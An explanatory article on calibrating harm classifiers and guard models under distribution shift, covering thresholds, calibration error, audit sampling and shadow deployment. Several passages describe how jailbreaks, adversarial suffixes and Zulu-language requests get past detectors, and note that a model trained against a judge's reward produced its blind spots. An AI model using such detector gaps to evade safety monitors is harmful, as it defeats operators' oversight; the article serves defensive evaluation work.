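# Keeping harm classifiers calibrated when the deployment distribution moves

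## What a harm score means and how its data can move

A harm classifier scores how likely a prompt, response or whole conversation is to be harmful under a stated policy. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to check the chatbot's inputs, outputs, or both, and block or review whatever scores too high. Some harm classifiers are small models built for the purpose. Others are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", called guard models. The developer uses labelled examples, called the calibration data, to adjust the scores and choose a cut-off. Live traffic differs from those examples from the first day and usually drifts further from them over time. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. How much the shift matters depends on what has changed and on which property of the score the operator was relying on.

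### From score to decision

A guard model produces text, so getting a number out of it takes an extra step, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out. Before each word the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. To get a score, one takes the logits *z* of the two possible verdicts, ignores the rest and renormalises:

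score = exp(*z*_unsafe) / (exp(*z*_unsafe) + exp(*z*_safe))

If the "unsafe" logit is 2 higher than the "safe" logit, the score is 0.88. This score comes only from the logits, so we have to measure whether 88% of the prompts with that score are actually harmful.

Hosted services return similar numbers. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag. In its example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence (flagged) and 0.38 for graphic violence (not flagged). Developers can base their own rules on the scores instead of using the flags, but OpenAI warns that such rules may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

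The threshold is the score above which the operator flags, blocks or reviews an item. It determines the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items flagged, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign items flagged. Together, these two rates make up the operating point. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a common way to set the threshold, which starts from a false-positive budget. With a budget of 1%, the operator scores a set of benign prompts and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. This method uses no harmful prompts, so it doesn't control the detection rate.

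### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

The figure developers most often publish for a classifier is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks items. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, so random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though an item that scored 0.8 now scores 0.4.

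A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the model's scores as calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category. However, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) evaluates the model with only one ranking measure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer who wants to treat a score of 0.86 as an 86% likelihood would have to check that on their own data.

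The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the observed share of harmful items, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in its bin. Suppose 1,000 labelled prompts fall into three bins:

| Score range | Prompts | Mean score | Harmful | Observed share | Gap |
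|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 900 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 60 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

ECE = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.033

In the top bin, where most operators would act, the scores overstate the probability of harm by 30 percentage points. The ECE is only 3.3% because it averages over all prompts, and most are benign, score near zero and would not be flagged anyway. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.30.

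The name ECE can also mislead, because it covers more than one way of binning. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses a version, also used by Liu and colleagues, that bins items by the model's confidence in whichever class it predicts. A harm score of 0.02 becomes a confidence of 0.98 in "safe" and lands in the same bin as harm scores near 1. In the example, the first and third rows merge into 940 predictions with a mean confidence of 97.7% and an accuracy of 97.3%, which shrinks the 30-point error to a third of a point. For a classifier whose positives are rare, binning by the harm score itself is safer.

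Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Qwen3Guard, for instance, ranks among the better guard models in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) but has a high ECE and many confident errors. Good ranking also does not guarantee a useful operating point. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a jailbreak detector that uses the internal activations of the model it protects, on a family of attacks that append an adversarial suffix to harmful requests. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for these attacks but detected 11.4% of them when the threshold was set for 5% false positives.

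The two numbers are compatible because most of the attacks score just below the threshold. If every attack in the family had the same score, one higher than 94.2% of benign prompts, AUROC would be 0.942, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores would miss every attack. The measured curve was nearly that steep, with detection rising from 11.4% to 100% as the realised false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

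A threshold can also fail while the ranking of scores stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, small linear classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. They froze each probe and its threshold, then swapped the language model for another public release. Across 18 such comparisons, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. In the worst case, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate went from 1.01% false positives to 15.12%. After the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, false positives instead dropped to about a twentieth of their former rate, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An update that raises every score by the same amount preserves their order but pushes benign prompts over a fixed threshold, so an operator who monitors only AUROC would have noticed neither failure.

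Some classifiers produce so few intermediate scores that there is hardly anywhere to set a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons in text before classifying, and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

### What the error rates mean in traffic

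The harm rate, also called prevalence, base rate or prior, is the share of prompts that are harmful. If it is 1%, then 100,000 prompts include 1,000 harmful ones and 99,000 benign ones. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of benign ones would flag 800 harmful prompts and 990 benign ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, would be 800 out of 1,790, or 44.7%, so more than half of the prompts it flags would be benign.

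| Per 100,000 prompts | Harm rate | False-positive rate | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 1.79% | 44.7% |
| Harm is rarer | 0.1% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 1.08% | 7.4% |
| Specialist domain | 1% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 5.75% | 13.9% |

In the second row, precision falls sharply even though the classifier performs exactly as before on each kind of prompt. The third row shows what might happen among toxicologists or security researchers, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

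Harm rates well below 1% are realistic for single categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the system behind OpenAI's moderation service, reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. In 100,000 prompts, a classifier that catches 80% of self-harm prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 32 of the 40 self-harm cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of about 3%.

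All of these figures come from one identity:

flagged share = harm rate × detection rate + (1 − harm rate) × false-positive rate

This equation is the law of total probability applied to the event "this prompt gets flagged". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) uses it as the starting point for estimating how common a class is. For our example classifier, it gives a flag rate of 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0179. Without labels, we can measure only the flag rate on the left-hand side. The right-hand side has three unknowns, and different combinations of them give the same flag rate.

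If the flagged share rises from 1.79% to 2.58%, the harm rate may have doubled to 2% while the classifier's error rates stayed the same, in which case precision has risen to 62%. Alternatively, the harm rate may have stayed at 1% while the false-positive rate rose to 1.8%. In that case, precision has fallen to 31% and the classifier is wrongly flagging nearly twice as many innocent users.

### Which factor moves

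To sort the possibilities, write *x* for the input and *y* for its label, harmful or benign. One can split the joint distribution of the two in either order:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) p(*y*|*x*) = p(*y*) p(*x*|*y*)

The first form multiplies the mix of inputs, p(*x*), by the chance that a given input is harmful, p(*y*|*x*). The second multiplies the harm rate, p(*y*), by the distribution of inputs among harmful or benign items, p(*x*|*y*). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

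Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs p(*x*) changes, but p(*y*|*x*) does not. Markov and colleagues found that prompts in OpenAI's production traffic were much longer than the texts in public datasets, which were often scraped from Wikipedia or Twitter, and that the prompts frequently contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Models trained on the public data did poorly on this traffic. The same kind of shift happens when a chatbot opens to a chemistry department, because users ask different questions but the meaning of each question stays the same. Both error rates can change because each is an average over inputs whose mix has changed.

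A classifier can lose calibration when the mix of inputs changes, even if p(*y*|*x*) does not, as Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. Calibration would survive if the score equaled p(*y*|*x*) for every input, but real classifiers give the same score to many different inputs. Suppose two kinds of prompt both score 0.8, but one is harmful 95% of the time and the other 35% of the time. If the first kind is three times as common, 80% of these prompts are harmful and the score is right. If the second kind becomes three times as common, only 50% are harmful, even though p(*y*|*x*) is the same for each prompt.

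In **label shift**, the harm rate p(*y*) changes, but harmful items look the same as before, and so do benign ones. Banning a batch of abusive accounts may come close to this if it reduces the number of harmful prompts without changing what they look like. Harm rates also differ between platforms. Using scores from the toxicity classifier Perspective API, Wu and Resnick estimated that 12.93% of comments on news topics were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. Perspective API goes out of service at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Moving a classifier from Reddit to YouTube would be pure label shift only if toxic comments read alike on both sites, which is doubtful.

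Label shift doesn't change the detection rate or the false-positive rate (second row of the table above), because each is measured within a single class and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. It does change calibration. By Bayes' rule, an input that has a 50% chance of being harmful when the harm rate is 1% has about a 9% chance when the harm rate is 0.1%. González and colleagues note that calibration is always relative to a particular sample, so a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples with different harm rates.

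**Concept shift** is a change in p(*y*|*x*), the chance that the same input counts as harmful. The most obvious cause is a new policy. Successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, came with different lists of hazards, so Shire and Kim excluded them from their main comparison. A change in context can also cause concept shift. The taxonomy of Markov and colleagues counts "I will kill you" as violence, though they accept that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. If an operator installs the classifier in a novel-writing app, the correct label for those same words changes. This differs from a prompt that contains the story, where *x* changes but the concept does not. The inputs and scores may look the same as before, in which case only new labels can reveal the shift.

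Methods that carry old labels over to new traffic compare how common an input is now with how common it was then. That ratio is undefined when the old frequency is zero, as it is for inputs the calibration data never contained. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, rules this case out with a condition called absolute continuity, which requires that anything with probability zero in the old data also have probability zero in the new. Tasche calls this a rather strong assumption. A novel input may fit the definition of covariate shift, because the rule for labelling it need not have changed, but the calibration data contain no evidence about how that rule applies to it.

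OpenAI's moderation service provides a starker case than slang coined after training. Several of its categories, including hate and harassment, cover only text, and according to the documentation, they score 0 for an image sent without text. The 0 means the service did not assess the image for those categories, but a rule that uses only the score will treat the image as safe. The service also returns a separate field listing the input types each score applies to.

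### Mixed shifts

Whether label shift or covariate shift is the more natural assumption depends partly on where the labels come from. Wu and Resnick distinguish data in which the label comes first and shapes the text from data in which the text comes first and someone judges it. If "harmful" means that the user intended harm, the intention comes before the text, and label shift is a sensible first guess. If it means that a reviewer judged that the text violates a policy, the text comes before the label, which favours covariate shift. Harm policies commonly mix intent with content, so neither assumption is reliable.

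In practice, shifts also occur together. The move from public datasets to OpenAI's traffic combined three kinds of shift, with longer inputs, very low harm rates and, according to Markov and colleagues, mismatched taxonomies. Tasche analyses factorizable joint shift, a family of combinations that amount to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. This family is more general than either shift alone, but it still excludes many combinations.

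A change in the mix of harms is especially easy to mistake for label shift. "Harmful" covers different things, and usually one of them grows while the others do not. Suppose the 80% detection rate is an average of 90% on fraud, which makes up three quarters of the harmful prompts, and 50% on self-harm, which makes up the rest. If the proportions swap, detection drops to 60%, even if the overall harm rate has not changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift. An operator who tracked fraud and self-harm separately would see two ordinary changes in prevalence, but one with a single "harmful" label would see the classifier get worse for no apparent reason.

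*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that we cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift using unlabeled data alone. Collecting more traffic is therefore not enough to tell which has occurred, and someone has to label a sample of the incoming traffic.

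## Checking calibration on live traffic

When researchers tested guard models and jailbreak detectors, calibration and error rates mostly did not carry over from one dataset to another. Most classifiers come with published test results, but operators generally can't rely on them to avoid labelling live traffic, which takes time and money.

### Guard models on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues measured ECE for nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. Among the six models that can classify prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, at 14.4%. All nine can classify responses, and MD-Judge had the lowest average ECE on that task, at 11.4%. ECE varied widely between benchmarks. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the prompts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The models were usually overconfident. On one mixed benchmark,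 Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence but were right less often than that.

Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. For the six guards that classify prompts, ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. WildGuard had the lowest ECE, and its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) on the same prompts was 92.8%. When the guards judged the responses to these attacks, ECE ranged from 12.1% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that a jailbreak changes the prompt's appearance more than the response's.

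Some of these figures also depend on the mix of prompts in the benchmark. All 239 HarmBench prompts in the test are harmful. If 70% of the prompts that score 0.7 in mixed traffic are harmful, a benchmark with only harmful prompts makes that score look 30 points too low.

Liu and colleagues then tried three calibration methods that leave the guard unchanged. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant *T*, fitted on labelled data. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.88 falls to 0.73. Contextual calibration needs no labels. It measures the guard's bias towards "safe" on an empty input, in this case a single space, and divides that bias out of every later score. Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the guard's average score over a batch of unlabelled items.

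Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 percentage points. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by at most 2.9 points. Batch calibration raised the prompt average for all six.

The exceptions show what the label-free methods assume. WildGuard gives a prompt containing only a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies the odds of harm for every prompt by 199. This cut WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 0.2% on a benchmark with only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where about two thirds of the prompts are benign. Batch calibration treats the average verdict as a bias, although the average may be correct. If 1% of prompts in live traffic are harmful, a calibrated guard has an average score of 0.01. Batch calibration would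 then multiply the odds of harm by 99, raising a score of 0.02 to 0.67.

Temperature scaling did much better in Hu's *Safety-Flag*, where fitting one temperature to each of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted the temperatures on half of a pooled set of items and measured ECE on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless requests with alarming wording, and applied the result to every other benchmark. The two studies also used different models, so the choice of fitting data may not explain the whole gap. But Liu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on just 100 items from the target dataset's training data beat the one from XSTest, so a small labelled sample from the target traffic seems to calibrate a classifier better than a larger one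 from elsewhere.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the scores and leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can change verdicts at any threshold except 0.5. The prompt whose score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 was above a threshold of 0.8 before scaling and is below it after, so an operator who rescales the scores has to move the threshold too.

Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* compares thirteen guards on seven benchmarks. The table shows five of them, with each guard's average ECE and its lowest and highest ECE on any one benchmark. LLaDA-Guard is the paper's own model.

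| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor. For every guard in the table, ECE depends more on the benchmark than on the choice of guard. An operator whose traffic resembles none of the seven benchmarks can't tell from these numbers whether to expect an ECE of 3% or 25%.

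Even a classifier with a low ECE can miss many harmful items. Of the models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability. On a benchmark of model responses, Jev had an ECE of 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6% for WildGuard. Yet it passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence. These errors barely affect the ECE because it is averaged over roughly 1,600 responses, most of them benign.

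### Thresholds set on clean prompts

An operator who never reads a score as a probability still depends on the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well thresholds carry over from one set of benign prompts to another. They ran four detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a baseline that detects unusual text, on each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot users.

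MTK, the detector from the suffix-attack example in the previous section, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts. At 27.2%, the 99,000 benign prompts in our running example would produce about 26,900 false alarms instead of the 4,950 the operator had planned for.

| Chat model | False positives, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, 1% budget |
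|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

A threshold set from 200 prompts is imprecise, but by the paper's calculation, chance would rarely push the false positive rate above 9%. Equally small samples of ToxicChat gave thresholds with fewer false positives, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Dolly prompts score lower than what real users type, which puts the threshold too low. MTK also uses some Dolly prompts as reference examples, which may widen the gap, but detectors that don't use them had the same problem. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly gave false positive rates above the 5% budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model.

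Tehabsim and colleagues then used about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts to set new thresholds, which brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Detection also fell, and on Llama-2 the average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier rate was high in large part because the old threshold was so low that it flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary users' prompts.

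The average over families hides some in which a detector misses almost every harmful request. With the new threshold, MTK on Llama-3 detected 0.2% of the suffix attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.918. On Llama-2 it detected 3.4% of requests in Zulu, with an AUROC of 0.902. To test whether the harmful requests, rather than the suffix, caused the failure, Tehabsim and colleagues ran 850 different requests with and without the suffix. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a chat model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and detection below 20%.

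At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what a large service could tolerate, the best internal detector was a simple linear probe on Llama-3, which averaged 41.6% detection. MTK on the same model had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but detected 17.4%.

Improving detection of one attack family can worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference examples with prompts shaped like the suffix attack and set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of the suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the suffix attacks. An operator who patches a detector therefore has to measure every family again, including those it handled well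 before.

All of these attacks were public, and nobody had tuned them against the detectors. ToxicChat and WildChat are also only stand-ins for any particular service's traffic, but they were much better ones than Dolly, which is a reason to go further and use the service's own prompts.

### Why flagged items are not enough

Most services already label some live traffic, because reviewers check what the classifier flags or what users appeal. Statisticians call these selective labels, since the classifier's decision determines which items get labeled. In the running example, a team that reviewed all 1,790 flagged prompts would know the precision exactly but would learn nothing about the 200 harmful prompts that the classifier missed. About one in every 490 of the 98,210 unflagged prompts is harmful.

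User reports do not fill the gap. People rarely report content they went looking for, and someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Across policies, these estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

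The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can measure how many harmful posts it misses. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 posts from 2025 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and another 1,000 at random from that year's whole stream. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts, which on its own would have made the system look good. But in the random sample, Bluesky had labelled only 6 of the 27 posts they judged harmful, a detection rate of 22%.

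Both numbers need some care. The sample had only 27 harmful posts, so a 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 9% to 42%. Bluesky's record also depended on how it applies each label. It had caught 6 of the 10 posts that fell under labels applied by automated tools, which cover pornography, nudity, graphic media and self-harm. It had caught none of the other 17, which fell under labels such as "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" that human moderators apply, usually after a report.

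The 83.7% has a different problem, which is that it gives nine labels equal weight. Singh and colleagues drew about 111 posts for each, so a label that Bluesky used 10,000 times counted as much as one it used 7 million times. The annotators agreed with every pornography label in the sample but with only 51% of the "rude" ones. Equal samples are a good way to learn about each label, but overall precision has to weight each label by how often Bluesky applied it, which brings it to about 95%.

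Singh and colleagues also looked for harmful posts that Bluesky's automated rules had missed. They took 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled automatically, found the most similar unlabelled post for each, and judged 36 of these neighbours to be misses. In 22 cases the image classifier's score had come close to a threshold, and in the other 14 the classifier had detected something relevant that the rules did not use. A search like this is a good way to find out why a system misses harmful posts, but it cannot give a miss rate, because the posts were picked for their resemblance to known harm.

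### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample avoids these problems if every live prompt has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. The chances can be equal, but an operator can reduce the number of labels needed by dividing the traffic into strata by score and sampling some strata more heavily. The operator has to log the score of every prompt, flagged or not, and record the sampling probability of each prompt drawn. Reviewers should label the prompts without seeing the scores, because the scores may influence their judgment.

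Suppose the operator divides the 100,000 prompts of the running example into three strata and labels 3,516 of them:

| Stratum | Prompts | Sampling probability | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,790 | 1/2 | 895 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 8,210 | 1/10 | 821 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Low scores | 90,000 | 1/50 | 1,800 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

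Each labelled prompt is weighted by the inverse of its sampling probability, so a prompt from the low-score stratum counts as 50 and one from the flagged stratum counts as 2. The weighted total is 1,000 harmful prompts, of which the classifier flagged 800, so the detection rate is 80%. The labelled prompts that the classifier flagged include 495 benign ones, which count as 990 and give a false-positive rate of 1%.

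Without the weights, the same labels would give badly misleading rates. The classifier flagged 400 of the 416 harmful prompts in the sample, an apparent detection rate of 96%, and 495 of the 3,100 benign ones, an apparent false-positive rate of 16%.

The sample from the low-score stratum contained only one harmful prompt. A 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the whole stratum might hold from 1 to about 280 harmful prompts. This uncertainty alone means the detection rate could be between 65% and 84%. Common shortcuts for computing intervals, such as resampling the labelled items, fail when a stratum's sample has no harmful items, because they give that stratum an interval of zero width.

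The operator can usefully divide the traffic by profession as well as by score. If 2% of the prompts come from chemists and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their benign prompts, the overall false-positive rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample of 3,000 benign prompts would contain about 60 from chemists, with perhaps three false alarms among them, which is consistent with a rate from 1% to 14%. Measuring the 5% to within two points takes about 460 benign prompts from chemists, so chemists need their own stratum. Languages do too, as do fields such as health, law and finance, which have their own benchmarks.

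For each domain, the operator then reports the false-positive rate, the miss rate and a reliability table like the one in the previous section, all with weights and intervals. A single ECE per domain is less helpful, because small samples inflate it. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 20 prompts a score of 0.5, the observed share of harmful ones will typically be off by about 9 points through chance alone, and every such gap adds to the ECE. For this reason, Hu pooled the benchmarks before computing ECE. The bins on either side of the threshold matter most to an operator, so they should get more of the labels.

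Intervals also assume that the labelled prompts are independent. Fifty prompts from one person running a script are closer to a single observation than to fifty. Evaluators can address this by sampling users first and then prompts within users, or by treating each user's prompts as one unit when computing the interval.

### How many labels it takes

Measuring a classifier's miss rate requires labeling far more traffic than measuring its false-positive rate, because nearly all traffic is benign and a random sample contains few harmful prompts.

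Suppose a classifier misses a share *m* of harmful prompts. The chance that it misses none of *n* independent harmful prompts is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The largest miss rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, an operator who finds no misses in 300 harmful prompts can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the operator would have to label about 30,000 randomly sampled prompts to find 300 harmful ones. At the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, the operator would have to label about 750,000.

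A classifier that misses one harmful prompt in five will not catch 300 in a row, but measuring its detection rate also takes many labels. Estimating a rate of 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 harmful prompts, which means labeling about 25,000 random prompts if 1% are harmful. A simple random sample of 3,516 prompts, the number labeled in the stratified example, would include about 35 harmful ones. If the classifier flagged 28 of them, the interval for its detection rate would run from 63% to 92%.

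The rule of three bounds the miss rate only for prompts like those tested. Testing on 300 harmful prompts from a benchmark would save money, but the bound wouldn't cover other kinds of prompts, and the suffix attacks show how different their miss rate can be. The rule also bounds only the average miss rate over the harmful prompts in the sample. If a new jailbreak makes up 1% of harmful prompts, a sample of 300 would include about three examples of it.

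The rule of three applies to a single stratum too. If none of the 1,800 labeled low-score prompts had been harmful, the harmful share of that stratum could still be as high as 3/1,800. Among 90,000 prompts, that is 150 misses, nearly as many as the operator found just below the threshold.

### Making each label go further

There are two ways to lower the bill: choosing the items more cleverly and having a model do some of the labelling. The Pinterest system does both. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight that depends on how many people saw it and how risky an existing classifier thinks it is:

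weight = views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The chance of drawing an item is its weight divided by the total weight. The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items, and the small constant ε gives even an item with a score of zero some chance of being drawn. As in the stratified example, the estimate divides each item's contribution by its sampling probability. The risk score affects which items get labelled, but not which labels they get. For chatbot traffic, where each prompt counts once, an operator could leave out the views.

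Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4 in three policy areas. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, going from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1. At γ = 4, a few items with tiny sampling probabilities, and therefore huge weights, dominated the estimate, and the effective sample size was about 1% of the number of labels. When they made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

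Pinterest samples items by score to measure prevalence, but miss rates are harder to measure this way. The worst misses are harmful items with very low scores, which are the least likely to be sampled. Using a different classifier to choose the items helps only if it misses different ones. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, when it would have missed about 3 if their errors were independent. A high minimum sampling rate for low-scoring items is therefore worth the extra labeling.

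For the labelling itself, Pinterest gives a multimodal language model the item and a written policy. This cut labelling costs by more than a factor of ten, but rare harms make the model's false positives a serious problem. Suppose 0.1% of items violate a policy and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest. Then about half of the violations it reports are mistakes. If the labelling model has a detection rate *r* and a false-positive rate *f*, one can correct the measured rate:

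true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.5%, a true harm rate of 1% would be measured as 1.4%, and the formula corrects this to 1%. The correction depends on accurate values of *r* and *f*. Dobi and colleagues estimate them from human labels on a subsample drawn with the same known probabilities, because a convenient test set may contain easier items than live traffic.

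Prediction-powered inference is a related method that does not need *r* and *f*. The operator has a model label a large sample and people label a small random part of it. The estimate is the average model label over the large sample, plus a correction equal to the average of the human label minus the model label on the small part.

Suppose the model marks 1.4% of 100,000 prompts as harmful. People then label a random 2,000 of these prompts, changing ten of the model's labels from harmful to harmless and two from harmless to harmful. By their labels, the model marked a net eight too many in 2,000, or 0.4 percentage points, so the estimated harm rate is 1.0%. The 95% interval is about ±0.35 points, compared with about ±0.45 from the 2,000 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take roughly 3,300 human labels. The gain is larger when the model's labels match the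 human labels more often. A poor model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

A language model's labels are least trustworthy for harm the classifier missed, because the language model may miss it too. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses, stratified by the verdicts of Jev and Qwen3Guard. The annotators judged that ten of the responses Jev had confidently passed were harmful. Lee and colleagues then tried language models as judges, including frontier models, and these caught at most one of the ten. The responses came from a model being trained with Jev's scores as a reward, so they probably contained more of Jev's blind spots than ordinary traffic would. Even so, an operator who wants to estimate the miss rate should use human labels for unflagged items and a language model's labels for the clearer cases.

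### Shadow deployment

An operator can also test a new classifier on live traffic before relying on it. In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores every prompt or response but blocks nothing, and the operator records what it would have blocked. Users do not see its decisions, so they do not rephrase their prompts to get around it. Conversations also continue, so reviewers can see the responses that blocking would have prevented.

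Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers this way in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. The abstract calls the 0.05% a refusal rate. It includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so it is not a false-positive rate.

Here the flagged share puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Nearly all traffic is benign, so even if every flagged exchange were benign, the rate would be only slightly above 0.05%. If 20 of every 50 flagged exchanges were harmful, it would be about 0.03%. The flagged share does not limit the miss rate in the same way, and the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% could in principle come from catching fewer harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues tested detection separately, with more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers. Those tests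 are good evidence about determined attackers, but they do not measure the miss rate in ordinary traffic.

A shadow deployment also lets the operator compare an old classifier with a new one using few labels. Suppose both score the same 100,000 exchanges, and the old one flags 380 while the new one flags 50, in line with Anthropic's two rates. They can disagree on at most 430 exchanges. Labelling the disagreements would show exactly how many harmful exchanges the new classifier gains or loses, because both classifiers treat the remaining exchanges the same way. To find harm that both miss, the operator still needs to label some of the exchanges that neither flagged.

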